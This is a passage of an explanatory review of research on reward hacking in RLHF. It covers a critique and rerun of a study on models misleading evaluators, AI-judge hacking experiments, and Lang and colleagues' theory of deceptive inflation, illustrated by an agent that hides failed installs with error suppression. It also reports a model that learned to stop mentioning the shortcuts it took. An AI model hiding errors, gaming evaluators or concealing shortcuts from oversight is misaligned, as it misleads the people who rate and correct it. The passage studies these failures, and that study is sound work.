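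These figures imply a low ceiling on accuracy. A policy that answered every settled question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time in training and 57% in validation. The original starting model was already right about 52% of the time.

The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o was asked whether the cut text settled the answer "unambiguously", and the opening of a story can make one option more likely without settling the answer. There is also some evidence that the policy could have learned more than it did, since correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness as a control. If the control used the same cut stories, which seems likely, the policy could gain at least something by choosing well.

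The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any part of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples without the story. Without the story, a reward model cannot distinguish an accurate quotation from an invented one, or a right answer from a wrong one that looks equally plausible. It can only reward arguments that resemble the ones people tended to approve of.

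The answer about open-access journals fits this account fairly well. The policy took its real quotation from the opening of the chapter, which the cut version would have included. It then invented an estimate about Australia. The reward model had no text to check either one against.

The critics' further claim that the paper never mentions these features of the setup is not quite right. An appendix table of the training data for each stage lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, but no story. However, the table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive part of it, so a careful reader could have taken both omissions for shorthand. The table doesn't indicate that the code cut the stories, and the main text calls the whole procedure a standard RLHF pipeline.

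### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then changed several things at once. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. To fit it, they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy chose first and argued afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble one from Khan and colleagues' study of debate.

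Accuracy now rose substantially. To see how much the full stories had contributed, the critics ran an ablation, which undoes one change and keeps the others. They again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, but kept the new model and new prompts.

| Run | Model | Story text | Order of output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original code** | Llama-2-7B | None for reward model, cut for policy | Answer, then argument | Fell slightly |
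| **All changes** | Llama-3.1-8B | Full for both | Reasoning, then answer | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| **Ablation** | Llama-3.1-8B | None for reward model, cut for policy | Reasoning, then answer | Stayed near chance |

The critics' training curves give slightly different figures for the run with all the changes, a rise from 36% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so the low starting point probably reflects answers that reached the length limit before naming an option. Such answers became more common in the first 75 of the 536 training steps, while the policy was learning the new format. Part of the rise therefore comes from the policy learning to finish its answers. The trained policy split its answers fairly evenly between the two letters.

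The last two rows of the table show that the full stories account for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, which supports the critics' main complaint. When the text was available, training against a reward model built from ordinary human preferences taught the policy to answer correctly far more often.

### The ablation contradicts part of the critique

The ablation also produced no reward hacking, which the critics define as the training reward rising while accuracy falls. Their summary attributes the hacking in the original experiment "entirely" to the missing text, but in that case removing the text again should have brought the hacking back. The new model or the new prompts therefore seem to have been enough to prevent it.

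The critics did not test those two changes separately. They also did not run Llama-2 with more of each story, which would have shown whether the missing text was necessary for the hacking in the original setup. It may have been, but the three runs cannot establish that. Chandna and colleagues argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappeared with a newer model or a modest change of prompt. That is a fair point, but it is a separate claim from saying that the missing text caused the whole result.

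The change of prompts may also have been larger than it sounds. The new prompts describe a checker that compares each quotation with the story and marks it verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. If the checker also ran in the ablation, the reward model still received some evidence about a story it could not read. Inventing a quotation would then have lowered the policy's reward, and the ablation would not have fully restored the original fault.

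The critics' definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the usual one, which does not require accuracy to fall. If the training reward rose in the ablation, as the algorithm is designed to make it do, then a policy whose accuracy stayed near chance was hacking the reward in the usual sense. Wen and colleagues' main claim did not depend on a fall in accuracy either, and the fall they reported under the general reward was only 1.8 points. The difference between a fall of that size and no change is too small to be strong evidence, particularly when the critics could do only a few runs because each run with full stories took eight A100 GPUs about three days.

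No people judged the answers from the rerun, so the critics measured neither approval nor the false positive rate. Their corrected experiment reversed only the original finding about correctness, not the entire result as they say. A policy can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch.

If accuracy had risen from 49% to 72% while the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original study with this reward, wrong answers that people accepted would have fallen from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. Users would have had a better model overall but been worse at noticing when it was wrong. The rerun can't rule this out, but it removes much of the reason to expect it, because the policy could now increase its reward by answering correctly more often.

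### The reply from the original researchers

The first posting of the critique included a reply from the original researchers, which the conference version leaves out. They describe the study as work on a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately build with a fault to study it. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, but the deception of human evaluators was not. They say they had not trained the model on deceptive examples, prompted it to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They also argue that a hackable reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional, and that intentionality is a spectrum.

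There is no reason to doubt this as a description of what they wanted to happen, but it fits less well with the paper's distinction between Denison and colleagues' deliberately flawed reward and behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A reward flawed by design is harder to present as a standard practice. The two experiments still differ, because Denison and colleagues chose flaws that led towards misbehaviour they already had in mind. Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore falls somewhere between the two categories, a point roughly conceded in the reply, which calls intentionality a spectrum.

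On the cut stories, the researchers reply that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. Leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts, though many other companies may not, and the cost of the critics' rerun gives this some support. But shortening inputs is different from removing the deciding evidence from almost nine questions in ten. A company with limited computing power could choose shorter passages, and it would probably investigate a model that answered "B" to nearly everything. The reply is more persuasive as a warning about careless training than as a description of what most developers do.

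The researchers defend not giving the reward model the passage by arguing that people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long passage. But in their own study, evaluators with the passage and three minutes did better than guessing on answers from the model before RLHF, which gives reason to doubt that defense. Obvious faults in the arguments may explain some of their success. Still, evaluators who search a passage imperfectly will sometimes catch an invented quotation, which a reward model can't do without the passage.

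Haste is also an odd explanation for the results with the task-specific reward, because that reward model was trained on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' evaluators, who had no time limit. Those evaluators could not read the full stories either, and the reply cites that precedent. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, they had other help, including opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. The reward model learned to imitate their verdicts without the information they had used to reach them.

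### The programming experiment

The critics examined the programming experiment only briefly and found less to object to. The code limited each problem description to 384 tokens and each program to another 384. This shortened about 35% of the descriptions according to the critics' summary, but roughly 30% according to the detailed section of the same post. Some reference solutions were also longer than the output limit. The critics could not determine how the imitation stage had handled these solutions because the original code for that stage was not available.

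They suggest that the limits might have changed the style of the programs. A program that exceeds the limit is cut off and fails its tests, so training may favour dense code that people find hard to read. A policy that receives only part of a problem might also add complicated code to cover conditions in the missing part. This could help explain the loss of readability, but only part of it fits the published examples. In the problem about rearranging 1s and −1s, the queue inside nested loops hardly looks like a way to save space.

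Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the token limits accounted for most of the effect on programs. The original control experiment supports their view, because the false positive rate rose much less when the reward required passing every test. If the control used the same token limits, the limits alone cannot have produced the effect, which must also have required an incomplete reward.

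The programming experiment has no close equivalent of the missing-story problem, because its reward came from running the program. The two tests covered too little, but their results were accurate for what they covered. The programming result is therefore better evidence that an incomplete reward can make errors harder for people to find. Its weaknesses are the small number of evaluators and the hand-written reward.

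Nobody appears to have repeated the human study for either task. The task-specific reward also has not been tested with full stories. The critics see no reason it would avoid the same problem, and they are probably right, because its reward model did not have the story during training or scoring.

### Similar results when the evaluator sees the whole task

If missing text were the only cause of this pattern, the pattern should disappear when evaluators see the whole problem and the whole solution. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether AI judges who saw both in full could still reward wrong answers. These experiments don't replace the human study, because people may not share an AI judge's weaknesses.

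In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school-level mathematics problems. Other language models judged the proposed solutions, seeing the problem but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of trained model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. In one pairing, it rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

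The judge, a model with seven billion parameters, accepted some very simple errors. One problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people, who had drawn 5, 8 and 28. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge had everything it needed to notice the mistake but accepted the solution.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers directly. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to the judges' rewards. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even in the control, so its accuracy under the judges may have stayed flat because it could not learn much from such short training. Researchers need to show that a policy was able to improve before they blame the reward for a lack of improvement, a point close to Chandna and colleagues' objection. Wang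 also left out the KL penalty, which would have restrained the policy.

A similar doubt applies to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which reports training four sizes of Qwen3 model against judges that couldn't see the right answers. By the end, the judges approved 79% to 95% of answers, while true accuracy was 16% to 39%, barely changed from its starting level. But according to Wang, the training suppressed the models' reasoning, which would have made correct answers harder to find.

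Google DeepMind's experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds because its policy clearly could improve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version of the training, the judge received the question and the policy's visible solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy then fell while the reward from the judge kept rising, and the judge's verdicts predicted correctness less reliably.

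*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an even sharper reversal in a policy trained on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved strongly at first and levelled off, then collapsed when the researchers kept training far past that point. Chandna and colleagues stopped their rerun after 536 steps. Their result shows that training with the full stories can improve accuracy over that period, but it doesn't show that the policy would have stayed honest under much longer training.

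### How later papers use the finding

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), which predates the critique, cites the results under the general reward as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF pipelines. The critique damages this interpretation more than any other, because correctness under that reward rose by 23 points when the critics used the full stories, a newer model and different prompts.

Papers published after the critique still cite the study without mentioning the missing text, though they claim less for it. Kenton and colleagues cite it as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs, and Wang similarly cites it as showing that reinforcement learning can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. Those statements remain defensible because people who had the passages accepted more wrong answers after training, and the critique gives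 no reason to think that these were miscounted. The study is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be in a model that had enough information to answer correctly.

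## Evaluators who see only part of the work

In the experiments on long passages, the reward model did not see the story, so it could not check answers against it. People who rate AI agents are often in a similar position. An agent may browse the web, run commands and edit files in the background, while the rater reads only a log or a short reply. Lang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) worked out mathematically what preference training rewards in that situation. The evaluator in their model has unlimited time and notices everything visible, but training can still reward a worse policy more than a better one.

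The main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It should install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, and it may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The CUDA installation sometimes fails. The evaluator sees a log of the commands' output but not the commands themselves. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages and keep its other output. If the CUDA installation fails, the log then contains a line about the drivers and nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

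### What the evaluator sees and believes

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including, for example, which software is on the computer and whether an error has occurred. One attempt at the task produces a sequence of states, s. Each state has a reward, and the true return G(s) is the sum of these rewards. It represents how much the evaluator would value the attempt if they could see all of it.

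What the evaluator actually sees is a sequence of observations, O(s), which in the example is the log. Different sequences can produce the same log, so the evaluator has to judge what probably happened. Their belief B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to each sequence s′ that might lie behind the log o. These probabilities add up to one but need not be accurate. The return as it appears to the evaluator is an average over that belief:

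G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Suppose that installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing the drivers but hiding a CUDA failure is worth −5. Both attempts produce the same log, which doesn't mention CUDA. An evaluator who reads it and thinks the two explanations equally likely values either attempt at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5), or −2. This undervalues the attempt that stopped after the drivers by 3 points and overvalues the one that hid a failure by 3 points.

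A policy can produce several sequences, since an installation may succeed or fail. Its true value, J, is the average of G over these sequences, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs.

The policy sees the whole state in this model, unlike in Wen and colleagues' experiment on long passages, where the policy also lacked most of the story. Their programming experiment fits the model better. If the "log" is the result of an evaluator's two or three simple tests, a correct program and one that fails only on difficult inputs produce the same log.

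### Why training maximises the apparent value

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator usually prefers the attempt that looks better, and does so more reliably the bigger the apparent difference. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, under the name Boltzmann rationality. In terms of the logarithm of the odds, it gives

log odds of preferring s₁ to s₂ = k · (G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))

where k is a positive number that measures how consistent the evaluator is. With k at 1, the evaluator in the example would prefer a hidden failure, which looks worth −2, to a failure that appears in the log and is worth −4, about 88% of the time. If the evaluator could see everything, they would prefer the logged failure 73% of the time, because the hidden one is really worth −5.

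The developer fits a reward model r to these choices as if the evaluator had seen the whole sequence:

log odds of preferring s₁ to s₂ = k · (r(s₁) − r(s₂))

Both formulas can hold for every pair only if r(s₁) − r(s₂) always equals G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂), so the reward model must equal G_obs plus a constant. Adding a constant to every score does not change which policy is best, so reinforcement learning on this reward optimizes the policy for J_obs.

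The reward model here predicts every choice the evaluator makes, and more comparisons of the same kind would bring it closer to G_obs rather than to G. Lang and colleagues point out that the same is true of Direct Preference Optimization.

### Looking better than the truth, and proving the truth at a cost

The gap between the apparent and true returns can go either way:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

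underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any one sequence, at least one of these is zero. A policy has an average of each, written Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues give names to the four ways a policy can change them:

| | Increases the error | Decreases the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Overestimation** | Inflating | Disillusioning |
| **Underestimation** | Downplaying | Justifying |

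The behaviors in the left-hand column mislead the evaluator, while those in the right-hand column inform them. Inflating and justifying both help a policy look good, and the two main definitions describe harmful versions of them. Each definition compares a policy π with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true value.

**Deceptive inflation** occurs if π has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(reference) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(reference).

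**Overjustification** occurs if π has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(reference) and J(π) < J(reference).

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both with an example from his childhood on Daniel Filan's podcast, in the episode *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but would rather play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He can also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. This is overjustification, because the parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and they wanted to watch television.

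The paper explains the second, less familiar idea with the example of a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest of the hour for planning. If the student instead spends the whole hour on the past week, the advisor is better informed, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics, where someone gives something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons replied that in overjustification the human bears the loss while the agent benefits. Filan also suggested that a developer worried about an agent's mistakes might be glad to give up some performance for better information. That seems right. Under the definition, extra information is a fault whenever it lowers the true return, so the developer's interest in oversight counts only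 if it is part of that return.

### The theorem and its proof

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy which wins on appearance and loses in truth must have at least one of these two faults. Their Theorem 4.5 requires that each state always produces the same observation. It then takes two policies:

- π_best has the highest possible true value, but not the highest possible apparent value.
- π_obs has the highest possible apparent value, but not the highest possible true value.

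Under these conditions, π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π_best.

The proof is a piece of accounting. For any sequence, the apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. If the evaluator overestimates by three points, for example, both sides are 3, and if they underestimate by three points, both sides are −3. Averaging over all the sequences a policy produces gives

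J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

This holds for both policies. Subtracting the equation for π_best from the one for π_obs and rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π_best)] + [Ē⁻(π_best) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π_best)] + [J(π_best) − J(π_obs)]

Both brackets on the right are positive because π_obs has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The left side is therefore positive, so at least one of its brackets must be too. If the first is positive, π_obs has a higher overestimation error as well as a higher apparent value, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has a lower underestimation error as well as a lower true value, which is overjustification.

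The proof needs π_obs to look strictly better than π_best. Suppose hiding errors and logging them look exactly equal in value, although hiding is worse in truth. A policy that hides errors then makes the evaluator overestimate more, but it doesn't meet the definition of deceptive inflation because its apparent value is no higher. It doesn't meet the definition of overjustification either if neither policy is underestimated. The theorem's first condition excludes such ties. (A restatement in the paper's appendix leaves that condition out, and this case would be a counterexample to it.)

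The argument doesn't require π_best to be the best policy. It works for any reference that is truly better but looks worse, and the appendix proves this more general form as a lemma. A developer could therefore compare a trained policy with, say, the model before training, though the conclusion can fail if the reference is not truly better. Emmons told Filan that he and his colleagues had considered letting readers choose any reference, but decided that the choice changed the meaning of the definition too much.

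The theorem classifies failures but doesn't estimate how often training picks the wrong policy or how much value is lost when it does. It also doesn't imply that every bad policy looks better than it is. In another of the paper's examples, the best action produces the same observation as a disastrous one, so training selects a mediocre action that is better than it looks.

### The suspicion needed to deter hidden errors

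In the installation example, each attempt lasts three steps. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation earns another 10, whether or not the agent suppressed errors, because it produces none. A failed installation loses 5 points if the error appears in the log and 5 + r if the agent hid it, where r is the evaluator's extra dislike of hidden failures. The installation succeeds with probability p.

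The outcome depends on how the evaluator interprets a log that mentions only the drivers. Let h be the probability they assign to a hidden failure, rather than to the agent having stopped after the drivers.

After a success, both versions of the command produce the same log and the same return, so they differ only after a failure. With normal logging, the evaluator sees the failure and values the attempt at 1 − 5, or −4. With errors suppressed, the evaluator sees the ambiguous log and values it at

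(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h · (5 + r)

Hiding the error looks better if this is greater than −4, and therefore if

h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance that a quiet log hides a failure will still, on average, reward the agent for hiding it, because the evaluator rates a suspected failure above a certain one. To deter hiding when the suspicion is only 50%, the evaluator would have to dislike a hidden failure twice as much as a visible one (r = 5).

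The probability of success doesn't appear in this threshold, but it affects which policy is truly best. The CUDA installation is worth attempting if p is greater than 1/3. With p and h both at 50% and r at 1, the values are as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

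Training favours the third policy, though the second is the best. The evaluator overestimates the third by 1.5 points on average and judges the second accurately, so this is deceptive inflation. The 1.5 points are the sum of the one point by which the third policy looks better than the second and the half point by which it is actually worse.

A very suspicious evaluator can cause the other fault, overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, and suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point but appears to be worth −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5 and appears to be worth the same, while attempting it with errors hidden appears to be worth about −2.9. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail,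 because a visible failure shows that the agent was not hiding one.

No level of evaluator suspicion leads to the right policy in this second case. Hiding errors looks better than stopping whenever the installation has some chance of success, because a failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a much better one. More suspicion only replaces a hidden failure with a pointless visible one.

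### A long log that nobody wants

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the default is to log only errors, so a successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in the log. The agent can add a `--verbose` flag to produce a detailed log, which the evaluator doesn't want to read.

Compared with installing Python alone, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success 5 − r, and a failure −1. Let d be the probability that the evaluator gives to a quiet success when the log mentions only Python. Then the three options have these apparent values:

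- Stopping after Python: 5d
- NumPy with default logging: p · 5d − (1 − p)
- NumPy with verbose logging: p · (5 − r) − (1 − p)

Lang and colleagues consider the case where the second option is truly best. It can never look best if the installation might fail, because stopping earns the same credit for a quiet log without risking a visible failure. Training will therefore choose one of the other two. It favours stopping if

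d > (p · (6 − r) − 1) / 5

and verbose logging if d is below that threshold. With p at 50% and r at 1, the threshold is 30%. A trusting evaluator ends up with an agent that does not install NumPy and gets credit for it anyway, while a doubtful one gets long logs.

The first outcome shows that the name "overjustification" can mislead, because a policy can meet the definition without showing the evaluator any evidence. With d at 90%, an agent that stops after Python is overestimated by 4.5 points, a clear case of deceptive inflation. It also counts as overjustification in the paper's results, because the best policy is slightly underestimated when a quiet installation succeeds, and a policy that never installs NumPy avoids this error but has a lower true return.

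Training may also favour hiding or revealing things that the agent did not cause. In a more abstract example, an episode starts at random in a good or a bad state, and the evaluator can't tell which. If it starts in the bad state, the agent can still collect a reward on the way to the end, but doing so reveals where it started. When the bad state is bad enough, training favours skipping the reward to hide the bad start. With the rewards reversed, training favours a detour that lowers the agent's reward but reveals a good start.

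### Simulations of the thresholds

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds with a simulated evaluator. They computed the exact probability of every choice the evaluator would make between two sequences, fitted a reward model with one number for each state, and calculated the best policy under the fitted rewards. They kept the probability of success at 50% and varied the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty.

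In the CUDA example, the chosen policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. The NumPy results also matched the formula, except in four settings where training produced verbose logging but the formula predicted the agent would skip NumPy.

The exceptions are probably due to the form of the reward model, which assigns one number to each state. In the NumPy example, no such assignment can reproduce the apparent returns. A visible failure scores 1 point lower than doing nothing, but 1 + 5d lower than stopping after Python, because stopping there earns credit for an installation that may have happened. The fitted number has to be a compromise, so it understates the penalty for a failure after Python and makes an attempt more attractive. This conflict does not arise in the CUDA example.

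These simulations confirm that the algebra is right and that ordinary fitting methods find the predicted policies. They are not evidence about people, because the simulated evaluator was built to follow the assumed choice formula. They involved no language model. Testing whether the same incentive matters in practice requires a more realistic task, such as advice about products whose features the customer can't check.

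### Which assumptions matter

A deterministic log can still be ambiguous, so assuming that observations are deterministic is less restrictive than it sounds. The assumption would fail if, say, the log randomly lost lines. The evaluator's choices would then be averages over several possible logs, and the step that turns choices into G_obs would no longer be exact. The accounting in the proof would still hold, however, so any policy that looked better but was worse would still have one of the two faults.

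Unlimited data is a stronger assumption. The result requires enough comparisons to reveal the evaluator's choice probabilities for every pair of sequences, a reward model that can represent them and an optimiser that finds the best policy. With limited data, a reward model makes additional mistakes, some of which could help. If it can read the full record of an attempt, and evaluators have marked down visible errors, it may give low scores to hidden errors too. With enough comparisons, it would learn that evaluators do not mark down errors they can't see. The KL penalty, which the theorem also leaves out, would slow the shift towards hiding errors but would not change its direction.

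Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not Boltzmann-rational. They argue that the assumption is optimistic, because it assumes that evaluators have consistent preferences and average correctly over their beliefs. People also probably don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, and at best have expectations about the few features they care about.

Changing how the evaluator chooses would not necessarily help. The researchers give an example with three outcomes, a, b and c, where c is the best and the other two are equally good. Outcomes b and c look identical, so the reward model must give them the same score however the evaluator chooses. An agent that aims for c sometimes gets a by accident. If b and c score higher than a, the agent aims for b, which gets the higher score every time. If they score lower, it aims for a. The agent could aim for c only if all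 three scores were equal, and then only by luck. The evaluator never sees what distinguishes b from c, so no rule for turning observations into choices can separate them.

The most important assumption is that the evaluator's belief stays the same whatever the policy does. Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly about both. For example, if the evaluator knows that the agent always attempts CUDA and always suppresses errors, then a log that mentions only the drivers must hide a failure, and the evaluator values it correctly.

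More generally, a perfect reasoner's estimates may be too high for some attempts and too low for others, but they average out to the truth across everything the policy does, so Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ must be equal, though not necessarily zero. This evaluator could give a correct verdict without reading the log by calculating how well the policy does on average.

An evaluator who knows the agent's general habits can still end up rewarding hidden errors. Suppose that an agent at the start of training hides errors in 10% of attempts and otherwise stops after the drivers, and that half of CUDA installations succeed. Only about 5% of its quiet logs conceal a failure, so an evaluator with accurate beliefs has good reason to trust them. Because of that trust, hiding errors increases the agent's reward, and training makes it more common. If the evaluator kept updating their belief accurately, hiding would have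 to account for more than 91% of attempts before they thought a quiet log was more than 83% likely to conceal a failure, which is the level of suspicion needed to deter hiding.

This makes the fixed belief a fairly realistic assumption for a single round of training, in which the developer collects comparisons from one version of the policy and optimises against them. Over repeated rounds, evaluators could become more suspicious, but only if they sometimes discover problems that were missing from a clean-looking log. Whether developers can do better by building the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model is a separate question.

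### Deception without a plan to deceive

The definition of deceptive inflation does not refer to what the agent intends or knows. Lang and colleagues took a general idea of deception from Park and colleagues and expressed it mathematically. The higher overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the higher apparent value represents what the agent pursues instead of the truth.

Emmons told Filan that they deliberately chose a definition that leaves out the agent's internal reasoning. An agent can learn to suppress errors by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator's mind, because attempts that hide them get better ratings. The definition fits the installation example, where the policy is found by value iteration, a standard algorithm that only compares numbers.

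Leaving intention out of the definition of deception creates some awkward cases. An agent might innocently open a refrigerator door and lead a very confused person to believe that it had cleaned the house. Emmons answered that the definition matches ordinary usage best when the policy comes from an optimisation process. Training would not particularly favour opening the refrigerator unless doing so brought better ratings, and if it did, it would make more sense to call the result deception.

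Few people would call an agent deceptive for standing still, even though reading a phone book aloud would have left a person better informed. The definition excludes such cases by counting only errors about the return, which leaves out facts nobody cares about, and by comparing the agent with a reference policy that does the task well rather than one that teaches as much as possible.

Training can also remove a visible sign of bad behaviour and leave the behaviour in place. In October 2026 Google published an analysis of a training run that had put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts to gain reward. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of them in the solutions became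 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training signal, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. As in the installation example, the record came to show less of the model's bad behaviour. But the figures come from a small, non-production run and concern pressure on written reasoning, not preference training on people's comparisons, so they don't show that human evaluators produce the same effect.

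## Whether modelling evaluators' beliefs repairs the feedback

Standard preference training fits the reward model as if evaluators had seen everything the agent did. A developer who knew what evaluators saw and how they interpreted it could drop that assumption. If an evaluator likes a clean log because they believe nothing failed, the developer could credit their approval to attempts in which nothing failed, rather than to the hidden failure that produced the log. Lang and colleagues worked out how much this correction can recover when the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

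### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose an agent backs up some files, and the log shows "done" whether it copied all of them or only half. A full copy is worth 10 points and a half copy −4. Doing nothing leaves an empty log and is worth 0. An evaluator who thinks the two kinds of copy equally likely values "done" at 3 points, and we can infer that number from enough comparisons with the empty log. But any two values that average 3 fit those comparisons equally well, so a reward model that gave the full copy −4 and the half copy 10 would predict the evaluator's choices as well as the true values do.

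Sometimes other attempts provide enough information to determine both values. Suppose a half copy consists of two steps, and each step also occurs in attempts with unambiguous logs. Comparing those attempts shows that the half copy is worth −4, so the full copy must be worth 10.

Theorem 5.2 in Lang and colleagues' paper shows that, in general, the feedback can't rule out two kinds of change to the returns, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. One adds the same constant to every return, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The other is any change that rewards for individual states could produce and that leaves the evaluator's estimate for every log the same.

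In symbols, B is a matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each log and a column for each sequence of states. Multiplying it by the true returns G gives the evaluator's estimate for each log. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains the changes that B averages to zero, such as adding 14 points to the half copy and taking 14 from the full one. Γ is the operation that adds up the rewards of the states in a sequence, and its image, im Γ, contains all the returns that such sums can produce. A return function G̃ leads to exactly the same choices as G if and only if

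G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant. Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity. The proof is short. The evaluator's choices depend only on differences between the entries of B · G, so two return functions lead to the same choices only if their estimates differ by a constant. Once that constant is removed, B must average the remaining difference to zero.

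### Why one installation example stays ambiguous

In the example of the agent that can hide a failed CUDA installation, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both kinds of success are worth 11 points, but the feedback reveals only their average. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 1 point for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors suppressed would fit the feedback just as well. Restricting the return function to im Γ doesn't rule out these values, because the two successes are separate states with separate rewards. A policy optimised for these wrong values would suppress errors every time.

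The same equations also allow value to shift between stopping after the drivers and hiding a failure. When the evaluator's suspicion is 50% and the extra penalty for hiding is one point, the feedback shows that the values of these two outcomes average −2. The true values, 1 and −5 respectively, fit that average, but so do −1 and −3. If hiding a failure is valued at −3, it looks better than logging it, because a visible failure is worth −4.

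This exchange depends on Lang and colleagues' simplifying assumption that the evaluator is as suspicious of a completely empty log as of one that mentions only the drivers. If the suspicion were 50% in one case and 80% in the other, the feedback would contain two different averages of the same two rewards, which together would determine both rewards. One of the paper's more abstract examples works this way. The evaluator can't tell two hidden states apart, but the states tend to last for different lengths of time, so a short silence and a long one give different averages.

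In the NumPy example, the only ambiguous log is the one that mentions just Python. The agent may have stopped after installing Python or gone on to install NumPy quietly. We can tell from other logs that a failed NumPy installation lowers the reward by one point when the agent tries it before installing Python. Because rewards are assigned to states, a failure must also lower the reward by one point after Python is installed, so stopping after Python is worth one point more than visibly failing to install NumPy next. We can then work out the value of a quiet success from the average for the ambiguous log, as long as the evaluator gives a quiet success some probability.

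The restriction to sums of state rewards prevented the standard reward model from reproducing the evaluator's estimates in this example. When the evaluator's beliefs are modelled, the same restriction removes the ambiguity, but the inference is reliable only if the evaluator's values fit the restriction. It would fail for someone who minded a failure more after a successful Python installation.

### Belief-aware training in the simulations

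Lang and colleagues tested the correction with their simulated evaluator. They kept the usual loss but had the reward model predict each choice from its returns averaged over the evaluator's beliefs, rather than from the returns themselves. They ran each setting ten times and got the same policy every time.

| Setting | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion of hiding** | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
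| **CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion of hiding** | Attempt CUDA, log errors | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| **NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust in quiet success** | Stop after Python | Default logging | Default logging |
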